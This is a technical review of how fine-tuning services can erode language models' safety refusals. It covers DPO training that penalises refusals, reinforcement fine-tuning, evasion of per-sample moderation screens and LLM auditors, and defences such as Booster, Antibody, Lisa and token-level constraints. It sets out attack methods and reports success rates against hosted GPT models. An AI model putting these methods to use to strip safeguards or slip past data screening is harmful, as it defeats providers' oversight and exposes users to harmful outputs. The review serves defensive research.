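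Chance also has a large effect on how much safety a model loses. He et al. trained on 100 random maths problems from GSM8K in five separate runs, and the average success rate for harmful requests was 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. If two customers used the same kind of data and the same settings, one could get a fairly safe model and the other a model that answers most harmful requests.

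### Why reducing over-refusal can weaken refusal

Careful settings may help less when the training objective penalises refusal, as it can in preference fine-tuning. A customer's model might refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a stalled computer program. An obvious fix is to collect such requests, mark a helpful answer to each as preferred and a refusal as rejected, and train with DPO.

For a request x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

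L = −log σ(β · u)

u = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] − [log π₀(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is the beta setting of a preference job, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity u measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training. It starts at zero, and training lowers the loss by raising u.

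Training can raise u by making the helpful answer more likely or by making the refusal less likely. If the model already gives the helpful answer with 98% probability, raising that to 100% adds only 0.02 to u. Almost all the improvement must then come from making the refusal less likely.

In the simplified model where the only options are to refuse or to comply, u is exactly the amount by which the refusal margin m on that request has fallen. By the same first-order argument as for supervised training, one step on x changes the margin on another request x′ by

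Δm(x′) ≈ −η · β · σ(−βu) · ⟨∇m(x′), ∇m(x)⟩

The DPO formula has β · σ(−βu) in place of the supervised formula's p(x), the probability of refusing x. For a harmless request that the model refuses 2% of the time, p(x) is 0.02. With β at 0.5, the DPO factor starts at 0.25 regardless of how often the model refuses x, which is more than 12 times as large. DPO can therefore weaken refusal even when the training data consist of requests that the model already answers.

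The push against refusal fades as u grows, but by then the damage may be large. With β at 0.5, u must reach 4.5 to reduce the loss from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.1. If the margin on a harmful request fell by the same amount, from 4 to −0.5, the model's refusal rate on that request would fall from 98% to 38%. Since the customer's data contain no harmful requests, the loss does not reward the model for continuing to refuse them.

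Supervised training on requests that the model wrongly refuses can have a similar effect, because p(x) is high for those requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when learning to answer them leads the model to answer harmful requests too.

### A realistic test of over-refusal training

In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a customer uses DPO to reduce over-refusal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests that it had wrongly refused. They measured over-refusal with the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, and attack success with HEx-PHI, averaging over five answers to each request.

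| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Attack success rate | 11.3% | 87.3% |

Wrongly refused requests fell from 22 to one, which is what the customer in this scenario wanted. But the model also went from refusing most harmful requests to answering most of them, and a customer who tested only for over-refusal would not have noticed.

The two changes are similar in size when expressed as refusal margins, although the change on harmful requests looks far larger in percentage points. If every answer not judged harmful counts as a refusal, the margin on harmful requests fell from 2.1 to −1.9, a shift of 4.0 logits. The margin on harmless requests fell from −2.3 to −5.5, a shift of 3.2. One would expect similar shifts if a shared control governs both kinds of refusal. The estimate is rough, partly because the final 0.4% refusal rate on harmless requests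 represents a single request.

The benefit may also be smaller than it appears. Yoon and colleagues seem to have measured over-refusal partly on requests they also used for training, so the model might do worse on new harmless requests.

Their gradient measurements support the idea of a shared control. On average, the DPO gradient from harmless data had a cosine similarity of 0.158 with the gradient for answering harmful requests and −0.135 with the gradient for refusing them. A supervised method that also used harmless data had similarities of 0.072 and 0.009, respectively. A DPO step therefore makes refusals of harmful requests less likely, while a supervised step leaves their likelihood almost unchanged and only makes answers somewhat more likely.

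The same pattern appeared during training. The preferred answers were likely throughout, while the rejected refusals became steadily less likely. Refusals of harmful requests became less likely at the same time, although the training data contained no harmful requests. In a further test on GPT-4o, the attack success rate reached 59.1% when the rejected answers were refusals but only 21.0% when they were something else. So most of the effect comes from penalising refusals, and preference training in general is much less damaging.

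### Results on OpenAI's models

Yoon and colleagues also ran their method through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on the four models that supported DPO in April 2026. Each job used ten harmless preference pairs, the minimum that OpenAI accepts, and cost between $0.10 and $1.70. The table adds two measures of utility, GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The original attack success rates in the table were calculated from the increases that Yoon and colleagues report.

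| Model | Attack success, before and after | GSM8K, before and after | IFEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9%, 59.1% | 86.3%, 92.2% | 91.1%, 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6%, 70.2% | 80.0%, 80.4% | 92.8%, 87.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9.8%, 54.8% | 85.3%, 86.4% | 91.3%, 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 5.9%, 81.7% | 82.5%, 76.7% | 85.6%, 75.7% |

These rates are lower than the 96% to 97% that the 2025 jailbreak study by Li, Wang and Li reached on similar models. But that study used disguised harmful data and the more generous any-of-five rule, while the Yoon study used harmless data and an average. Yoon and colleagues' judge scored only whether the model tried to help with the harmful aim, so the rates don't measure how useful the answers were.

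The trained models kept most of their abilities. Three of the four did at least as well on GSM8K as before, although all four lost between 2.5 and 10 points on IFEval. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is less informative because three of the original models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Three supervised methods that Yoon and colleagues ran for comparison did much more damage to the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.5% to about 2%, and its score on IFEval fell from 85.6% to around 20%. A model this damaged is of little use to an attacker, and an honest customer would immediately notice the problem. However, the researchers appear to have used the same training settings for every method, so gentler settings might have preserved some of the model's abilities.

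Limiting training to a small adapter offered no protection. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's success rate was 84.6% with LoRA and 63.3% with full fine-tuning. Open models have no minimum job size, so the method could train on a single preference pair, which was enough to raise the success rate substantially.

Google Cloud and AWS also offer preference fine-tuning, but Yoon and colleagues tested neither. They caution that a provider may apply safeguards their study did not cover, such as human review.

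### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning has received less attention. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, late 2025) described the safety effects of one common form as "largely unexplored". In this form, the grader only checks whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing a maths result with the known solution. The study comes from AWS, which sells reinforcement fine-tuning, and it tested open-weight Qwen2.5 models outside any hosted service.

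The clearest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and three models trained from it. The original model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of 1,000 harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. The rate was 15.7% after reinforcement learning on maths, and 27.5% and 50.3% for two models that other researchers had trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The training data differed as well as the method, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

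Across all the models and test sets, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while supervised training raised it by 24.8. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind maintains safety, but their average includes maths models that answered 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests harmfully before the training and so had little safety to lose. The rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be sampling error, although the same model's results on four smaller test sets changed by no more than 2.5 points.

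They also give a theoretical reason why safety might survive. Let p₀(r) be the original probability that a model answers in a certain way r, and g(r) the chance that such an answer earns the reward. If training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the original model, the best possible result is

p*(r) = p₀(r) · e^(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If safe and unsafe ways of answering are equally likely to earn the reward, training favours neither and safety stays the same. This is plausible for a grader that checks maths.

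Under the same formula, a grader that gave 1 for complying with a request and 0 for refusing it would lower the refusal margin by 1/β. With the values of β that Cho and colleagues used, that would be at least 1,000 logits, so the penalty for moving away from the original model would not preserve refusal. Real training stops long before this theoretical optimum, but a customer who rewards the model only for being helpful may still be training it not to refuse.

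A grader can also strengthen safety. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards a model for refusing requests labelled harmful and not refusing the rest. *Self-ReSET* (2026) rewards answers that are both safe and free of needless refusal. At a fine-tuning service, though, the customer writes the grader, and a customer who wants a model that is better at maths has no particular reason to include safety.

Reinforcement learning may also do less damage because it trains on the model's own answers, which mostly open in ways that were already likely. A supervised example can instead train the model on an unfamiliar opening, and so disrupt the part of the answer where refusals begin. Cho and colleagues did not test this explanation.

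### What a customer can do to keep refusal intact

Customers who want to reduce over-refusal should first try changing the model's instructions, which leaves the weights unchanged. If they do use DPO, they could add pairs in which the preferred answer refuses a truly harmful request, so that the loss no longer always favours answering. Yoon and colleagues did not test this remedy, and a provider's data check might block such requests. For other aims, such as a better tone, customers can compare a good answer with a weaker one and keep refusals out of the rejected answers.

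There is better evidence for adding safety examples to supervised data. In tests by Guan and colleagues, adding as few as five made the trained model less harmful. Adding more helped further when the examples came from a dataset of mostly explicit refusals, but sometimes made the result slightly worse when the dataset contained many neutral answers.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests. The theoretical analysis in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that safety data work better when they overlap with the task data. A bank, for example, would therefore do well to include refusals of requests for help with money laundering or forged statements, written in the same style as its other examples.

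Removing the riskiest harmless examples is harder to recommend. When He and colleagues trained on the 100 GSM8K problems they had ranked least risky, the attack success rate was 19.4%, compared with 41.0% for random ones. Accuracy rose from 18.4% to 19.2% with the least risky problems and to 21.0% with random ones. They describe the utility as similar, and on 500 test questions the difference could be chance, but the less risky problems may also have taught the model less. The ranking needs gradients, so a customer would have to compute it on an open model. It is easier to vary the format, so that not every answer is a list or a single word.

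Customers can also start with a low learning rate and few epochs, and increase them only if the model has not learned the task. Yoon and colleagues found that the attack success rate kept rising as the training loss fell, so training a model more than the task requires reduces its safety with no benefit. If the service saves checkpoints, an earlier one may do the task almost as well and refuse harmful requests more reliably.

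Whatever the customer does, they need to test the model on harmful requests before and after training and look at the results by category. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can meet a limit on average safety loss while getting much worse on a substantial share of requests. If the overall success rate of harmful requests rises from 2% to 5% across ten equal categories, the cause could be a single category that went from 2% to 32%. Qi and colleagues saw uneven losses of this kind when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless data. Because results vary so much between runs, a customer who retrains a model every month needs to repeat the test each time, even if only the latest batch of examples has changed.

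## Screening the training data

Providers usually screen training data with a moderation classifier, a model that scores text for several kinds of harm. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free classifier for developers, lists 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts. The classifier gives the text a score between 0 and 1 in each category and flags it if any score passes a cutoff, which can be well below one half. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35.

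### From a score to a rejected job

The provider also needs a rule for how many flagged examples a file may contain. OpenAI tells customers that a rejected file has "too many examples" that violate its policies, but gives no number. *No, of Course I Can!* assumed that a job would fail if the provider's filter blocked more than 15% of the examples, but the 2025 jailbreak study by Li and colleagues reports that a single flagged example was enough to make a job fail.

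A limit on the share of flagged examples gives poor protection, because the damage depends mainly on the number of harmful examples. In a file of 5,000 examples, a 15% limit would allow 750 flagged ones, but as few as ten harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Bowen and colleagues thought OpenAI's screening missed their data in 2024 because it used such a limit. They suspected OpenAI avoided a stricter threshold because it would produce many false positives.

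A rule that rejects a file for a single flag has the opposite problem. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless example with probability q, and its errors are independent, an honest file of n examples fails with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| False positive rate per example | 50 examples | 500 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

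If one flagged example is enough to reject a job, even a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless example in 1,000 would reject almost all large ones. In practice, the errors cluster by subject, so a shop that trains a model on questions about deliveries may never see a false alarm, while a hospital may see one in every file.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives some idea of the public classifier's accuracy by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's texts that the classifier flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier would score 1. In tests from its release in September 2024, the classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content, but only 0.747 for illicit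 instructions and 0.673 for self-harm instructions.

Precision also depends on how common harmful text is. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one example in 1,000 is harmful, only about 8% of the flags are correct.

### What screening catches

Moderation classifiers are good at catching openly harmful data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) screened sets of 400 answers with Llama Guard, Meta's open moderation model, and with GPT-4o as a judge. Both flagged more than 75% of the answers in sets of bad medical advice and risky financial advice. If a filter catches each example with 75% probability, independently of the others, ten examples would all pass less than once in a million attempts. A service that used such a filter and rejected any dataset with a flagged example would therefore stop the original ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

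The same two screens flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any set that taught a model false facts. Yet one kind of false-fact data misaligned the model, meaning that it began to behave in ways its developer did not intend. This experiment was not about refusal, but it shows that data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a content filter is designed to find.

A classifier can also flag the wrong examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), which mainly tests auditors that also query the model, ran its attack data through OpenAI's classifier. The classifier flagged nothing in most of the data sets. One set was HelpSteer, an ordinary public data set from Nvidia, with 1% adversarial examples mixed in. The classifier flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage that begins by calling death "a funny thing", but it flagged none of the adversarial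 examples. A strict rule would have rejected this attack only because of the HelpSteer examples, and would also have rejected an honest customer who trained on HelpSteer alone.

### The limit on judging examples one at a time

A better classifier would fix some of these errors. But any check that judges each example by itself is also limited in principle, as two coins can illustrate.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins many times. In one case the coins are independent, and in the other the second coin always lands the same way as the first. An observer who sees only one coin sees heads about half the time in both cases, and cannot tell which case it is, however many tosses they watch. An observer who sees both coins can tell quickly, because independent coins have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on ten tosses in a row.

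Per-sample screening sees one coin at a time. Let F be the share of honest examples that a check flags and D the share of an attacker's examples that it flags. If the attacker's examples, taken singly, have the same distribution as honest ones, then D = F for every possible classifier and every cutoff. If the two distributions differ slightly, then

D − F ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of possible examples. With δ at 0.02, a check that wrongly flags 1% of honest examples can flag at most 3% of the attacker's.

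Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that attacks on real services can come close to this situation. They consider attacks in which every training example and every later query follows the provider's rules when read by itself. The original model could also plausibly have written the model's part of each exchange.

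The argument assumes that providers permit some requests containing harmful text if the task itself is harmless, such as translating or classifying the text. It also assumes that a model can answer a question in more than one acceptable way, and that the same kinds of variation recur across many questions. Harmful information can then lie in the relation between examples, even though each example is harmless on its own.

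Both assumptions are realistic. Companies that moderate online forums need models to read abusive text, and nearly all language models can phrase an answer in several ways. A provider could ban harmful text from training data, but the first assumption only has to hold when the customer later queries the model. When Davies and colleagues trained GPT-4o without any harmful text, it still answered between 69% and 98% of harmful multiple-choice questions correctly in four tests without monitoring. When they included harmful text in otherwise permitted training requests, it correctly answered 98.4% of the questions about explosives and all of those about copyright violation. Guessing among four options would give 25%. They trained the models through OpenAI's service, which screened the data.

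These results do not show that the attacker's examples had exactly the same distribution as honest ones. Davies and colleagues assume, reasonably, that a per-sample monitor should not flag natural and harmless exchanges. A provider willing to flag them anyway would stop some attacks but would also block many honest customers. The experiments also used only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained on similar questions whose answers they already knew. They do not consider their attack the most practical available. Yoon and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that other attacks have evaded moderation by hiding harmful content in encoded or disguised training data.

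### Checks on whole data sets

The argument does not cover checks that compare examples with one another or keep a record of a customer's earlier jobs. These checks have access to both coins, but the provider may not know which coins to compare. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 coins. If all the coins are independent, a check that flags every pair that agrees on ten tosses in a row will raise about 488 false alarms on average. After 30 tosses, that number falls to about 0.0005. More data therefore helps the provider, at least when the suspicious pattern is simple and the provider knows what kind of pattern to look for.

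An adaptive attacker would try to make the pattern more complex. Davies and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on a version of their data designed to be harder to detect in groups, and the model learned the task with a small loss of accuracy. They did not test that version against a check of the whole dataset, so it is unclear how much harder it would be to detect.

Pooling examples can help considerably when each carries even a weak signal. In *Knowingly Wrong*, a classifier based on word counts distinguished the two kinds of false-fact data with 89.3% accuracy per answer. It was still right 71.8% of the time when it used only function words such as "the" and "of". Even at the lower accuracy, a majority vote over 100 answers of one kind would be wrong less than once in 100,000 votes if the classifier's errors were independent and equally common for both kinds. But the researchers trained the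 classifier on labelled examples of both kinds, which a provider facing a new attack does not have.

### Language models as auditors

A provider can also ask a capable language model whether training data seem intended to weaken safety, even if the content is harmless. Yoon and colleagues tested this on five data sets, all built from the same ten harmless requests. They used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 as auditors, and each judged every example ten times.

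| Data set | Flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | Flagged by the five auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs from Yoon and colleagues | 0% | 0% for four auditors, 8% for one |
| A supervised method with harmless answers | 0% | 0% |
| Data that encourage obedience | 0% | 100% |
| Data based on *No, of Course I Can!* | 0% | 98% to 100% |
| Data based on *Attack via Overfitting* | 0% | 62% to 100% |

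The auditors detected three methods that the moderation tool missed completely. Newer and larger models were not always better auditors. On the data based on *Attack via Overfitting*, GPT-5-mini flagged 64% of examples and DeepSeek V4 Pro 62%, while the other three auditors flagged every example.

Only Claude Opus 4.7 flagged any of the preference pairs, and it did so in 8% of trials. If a service rejected every job with at least one flag, this rate would stop about 57% of ten-pair jobs, assuming independent judgements. But an honest customer trying to reduce over-refusal could submit the same kind of pairs and would face the same chance of rejection.

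Yoon and colleagues did not include data from ordinary customers, so the test gives no false positive rate. The near-zero results on two of the sets show that the auditors do not flag everything, but both sets consisted of everyday requests. The auditors might flag a security company's training data or a psychiatrist's notes much more often.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked the method from *Attack via Overfitting* on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but not on GPT-4o. Yoon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI already recognises the pattern. The public moderation tool flagged none of these examples, so OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning jobs evidently catch more than that tool does. They can stop some attacks that use only harmless content, at least when OpenAI knows the method.

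The preference pairs pose a different problem from the one Davies and colleagues describe. Checking the dataset as a whole would reveal no hidden pattern, because the attacker's file can be identical to an honest customer's. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors consider what the training objective will do to the model. This seems right, since penalising refusals weakens safety whatever the customer intends. A provider could warn every customer who submits such a job, or ask for examples that preserve refusals of harmful requests, without deciding who is an attacker.

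### The cost to legitimate customers

Some customers cannot avoid submitting text that resembles harmful content. OpenAI's violence category covers text that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", as many medical records do. Its self-harm category also covers depictions, so a psychiatric clinic's notes could trigger it.

The published evidence from medicine concerns filters on queries to a model, but the same kinds of text would appear in training data. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, Microsoft's filter blocked three of 200 emergency department notes. If a training filter flagged notes at the same rate and one flag were enough to reject a job, about 53% of files with 50 notes would be rejected. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the default filter classified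 some prompts as violent, and the team solved the problem with a custom configuration. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* reports that a chatbot's restricted configuration on Azure kept it from answering some questions that people had asked a clinic's telephone line.

Microsoft's customers cannot change the thresholds for the training data check, even if they have a custom configuration for queries. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes an organization that had permission to modify its content filters but still could not train a classifier. Microsoft's check rejected the data for violence, with a count of 70 in the error message. Ayala explained that the flagged examples were essential to the task. A model that has to recognise violent text needs to see some during training.

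Moderation companies face this problem with most of their data, and existing tools handle some of it badly. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which Google's Perspective tool performed poorly on replies that oppose hate speech and on slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. Raising the cutoff would let through more of this legitimate text but also more abuse. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found this trade-off in every language it studied, with tools that included GPT-5.1. Fully automated moderation would either act against large amounts of harmless content or miss a substantial share of hate speech.

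Security companies have a similar difficulty with OpenAI's illicit category, which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. A defender and a criminal may want the same explanation of how attackers break into a network. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so the filter may flag data even from customers who are trying to preserve a model's refusals.

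Customers often struggle to find out why their files were rejected. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* reports that OpenAI rejected a file although its moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. *Fine-tuning blocked* describes the same problem with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, while GPT-3.5 accepted the file. *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* describes the rejection of data that had passed in earlier jobs. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a similar mismatch between the results of OpenAI's tool and Microsoft's check. These are customers' accounts, and outsiders cannot verify that the data were harmless.

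One participant in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* found that only trial and error worked. Trial and error is risky for an honest customer because it can look like an attacker's probing, and OpenAI can restrict accounts after repeated suspicious activity.

Providers could reduce these problems by reviewing flagged jobs instead of rejecting them automatically. OpenAI similarly tells its developers to treat moderation scores as signals. Human reviewers could distinguish a hospital's records from instructions for violence much more reliably than a simple threshold can, but they would have to read confidential records. For a medical customer, a provider might instead verify the organization and its purpose, relax the data check, and rely more on tests of the finished model.

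## Protecting refusal during training

Some harmful examples will get past any screen, and harmless data can weaken refusals too, so a provider may also want to change how the model is trained. At a hosted service, only the provider can do this, because it runs the training code. Some published defences prepare the model before customers train it, mix safety examples into the customer's data, or limit how much training can change the model. Others repair the model after training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) objects that repair requires the provider to know which models or examples an attack has compromised, and that the provider rarely knows this. But a provider could run the same repair on every model.

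### Preparing the model in advance

Preparing the model takes little work because the provider does it once for all customers. One method, Booster, tries to make harmful examples less effective before anyone submits them. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes Booster and builds on it.

Let L_harm be the model's loss on a set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It is high when the model is unlikely to give those answers. Booster measures how much a small amount of harmful training would lower it:

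L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ*)

Here θ stands for the model's current weights, and θ* for the weights after one step of fixed length ρ in the direction that lowers L_harm fastest. The provider then trains the model to minimise

L_align(θ) + λ · L_sharp(θ)

L_align is the ordinary safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and λ sets how much the extra term counts.

To first order, L_sharp equals ρ times the length of the gradient of L_harm. Minimising L_sharp therefore shrinks the gradients that harmful examples will produce later. Under plain gradient descent, one step on harmful data lowers L_harm by about η times the square of the gradient's length, so halving that length cuts the initial rate of damage to a quarter.

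This protection holds only near the model's starting weights. Once training has moved the weights some distance, the gradients may be large again. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model prepared in advance may not withstand very long training or a high learning rate, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

The amount of harmful data matters too. Nguyen and colleagues tested Booster on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 training examples and measured the harmful score, the attack success rate as judged by a moderation classifier. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the score was 1.8% with Booster and 10.7% without a defence. When 25% were harmful, it was 13.5% with Booster and 27.9% without.

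### Mixing in safety examples

A provider can also add its own examples to each customer's data, pairing harmful requests with refusals. The two-option model, in which the model either refuses or complies, gives an idea of how many it would need. Suppose the customer's file contains H harmful examples and the provider adds S refusals of similar requests. If the model refuses with probability p, a training step on a harmful example lowers the refusal margin in proportion to p, and a step on a refusal raises it in proportion to 1 − p. The two effects balance when

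H · p = S · (1 − p), so p = S / (S + H)

With 50 safety examples, the model would refuse 88% of the time if seven harmful examples got into training, 50% if 50 did, and 8% if 580 did. Safety examples are therefore much more useful combined with a good filter than on their own.

The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell the provider's examples from the customer's. If the customer's harmful examples share a feature that the provider's lack, the model can learn to comply with harmful requests when that feature is present and refuse them when it is absent, as Llama-2-7B-Chat did when researchers trained it to.

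Providers can use a backdoor to preserve a model's refusals. In backdoor alignment, the provider trains the model on safety examples that each start with a secret prompt, then adds that prompt to later queries so that the model refuses harmful ones. Another method, Lisa, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and penalises large changes to the weights.

Results for Lisa differ widely between studies. Nguyen and colleagues found that it reduced the harmful score of Gemma-2-9B from 32.1% to 13.0% when 20% of the data were harmful. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on the instruction-tuned version of the same model with only 10% harmful data, and the score was 32.2%, higher than the 27.3% without a defence. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though, it roughly halved the score, from 27.6% to 14.8%. A provider can't assume that a defence that worked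 on a similar model will work on its own.

### Holding the first words in place

Because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, Qi and colleagues, in their paper on shallow safety training, proposed constraining those tokens more than the rest. For a request x and a training answer y, they replace the ordinary supervised loss with

L = −Σ (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · r_t)

r_t = log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π₀(y_t | x, y_<t)

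The sum runs over the positions t in the training answer, where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t are the tokens before it. The model in training assigns y_t the probability π(y_t | x, y_<t), and the original model assigns it π₀(y_t | x, y_<t). So r_t measures how much more likely training has made the token, and it starts at zero.

The function σ is the same as in DPO. The term −log σ(β_t · r_t) falls towards zero as r_t grows, so making a token even more likely lowers the loss by less and less. The provider sets β_t separately for each position, and a higher value makes this effect shrink sooner. The factor 2/β_t gives every position the same starting gradient as in ordinary training.

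The gradient shows the effect most clearly. It is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by a weight

w_t = 2 / (1 + R_t^β_t)

where R_t is the number of times more likely the token has become. The table gives this weight for the values of β_t that Qi and colleagues chose.

| Position in the answer | β_t | Weight when the token is 10 times more likely | Weight when it is 1,000 times more likely |
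|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 48% | 6% |
| Second to fifth tokens | 2 | 2% | 0.0002% |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 89% | 67% |

If the third token of a harmful answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and training raises it to 1%, further training pushes that probability up only 2% as hard as ordinary training would. Later tokens can change almost freely, so the customer can still teach the model a task. The push never falls to zero, however, so long or aggressive training could still overcome the constraint.

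Qi and colleagues compared ordinary and constrained training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task score is accuracy for maths and overlap with reference answers for dialogue summaries and database queries.

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary and constrained | Task score, ordinary and constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9%, 4.6% | |
| Examples that encourage obedience | 79.5%, 8.1% | |
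| Conditional behaviour, feature present | 90.9%, 10.9% | |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4%, 3.2% | 51.7, 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4%, 3.2% | 99.1, 98.5 |
| GSM8K maths problems | 3.3%, 2.0% | 41.7, 37.4 |

The constraint preserved most refusals under all three attacks and only slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The largest drop was 4.3 points on maths, and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT showed no such drop.

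Liu and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, mostly maths problems but including 100 harmful examples, the method reduced the harmful score only from 27.6% to 17.6%. When they replaced the maths problems with film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the score fell only from 34.2% to 29.3%, and accuracy on the task dropped from 94.5% to 87.8%. Accuracy probably dropped because the answer to a classification task is often a single word, so a constraint on the first five tokens covers all of it.

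*No, of Course I Can!* proposes protecting the opening of each answer without changing the training. The original model writes the first 15 tokens, usually about a sentence, and the fine-tuned model continues from there. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced the attack success rate after training on an ordinary harmless dataset from 47% to 14%, close to the 9% before any fine-tuning. After training on openly harmful data, it only reduced the rate from 96% to 72%. The version presented at ICLR 2026 concludes that protecting only the opening words is not enough, because the kind of attack it identifies reaches beyond them.

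The proposal would also be awkward for some customers. A model trained to adopt a company's tone would still open each answer in the original model's tone, and if a model were trained to give one-word labels, the original model would write every label. The study presents the method mainly to show how shallow earlier attacks were, and suggests combining it with other defences.

### Antibody: giving suspicious examples less weight

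Antibody combines preparation with a change to the customer's training. The provider first trains the model with an improved version of Booster, which adjusts λ at every step instead of keeping it constant. λ is zero if ordinary safety training is already reducing L_sharp fast enough, and otherwise just large enough to keep L_sharp falling.

During the customer's job, Antibody gives each example i in a batch a score that compares the customer's answer with a generic refusal, y_r:

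s_i = log π(y_i | x_i) − log π(y_r | x_i)

w_i = e^(s_i/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ)

The sum runs over all examples j in the batch, so the weights add up to 1. Training multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. If the model is much more likely to refuse than to give the customer's answer, the score is low and the example has little influence. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights depend on the scores. If two examples' scores differ by 3τ, their weights differ by a factor of about 20.

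Any harmful examples that get through make the model less likely to refuse, which raises the weights of other harmful examples and could weaken refusal further. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a term to the preparation stage that trains the model to keep refusing even after a simulated step of harmful training.

The method requires the provider to control both stages and to have two datasets of its own, one pairing harmful requests with refusals and the other with harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the customer's harmful examples are not in the provider's set, but in their experiments both came from an enriched version of the BeaverTails dataset, and the test requests also came from BeaverTails. The shared source makes the task easier than it would be for a provider that had never seen the attacker's kind of data.

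The main tests fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, up to 25% of them harmful. With 20% harmful data, preparation alone reduced the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and then adding the refusal term reduced it to 1.2%. The scores for Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B were below 1%.

Antibody did much worse when the customer's data consisted of general instructions instead of maths problems or classification tasks. Its harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training and 11.4% for Lisa. One reason may be that this job ran for 100 epochs instead of 20. Another may be that long answers have a low total probability even when they are harmless, so the score s_i may not distinguish them as well from harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran this test only once, to save money, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

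### Surgery: changing where the model attends

Surgery acts only during the customer's fine-tuning job. It targets attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. A model has many attention heads, and each distributes its attention differently. Many heads put a large share on one token that carries little meaning, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink.

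Liu and colleagues define a head's sink value, α_h, as the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink token. They then compare its value on harmful answers with its value on refusals:

d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

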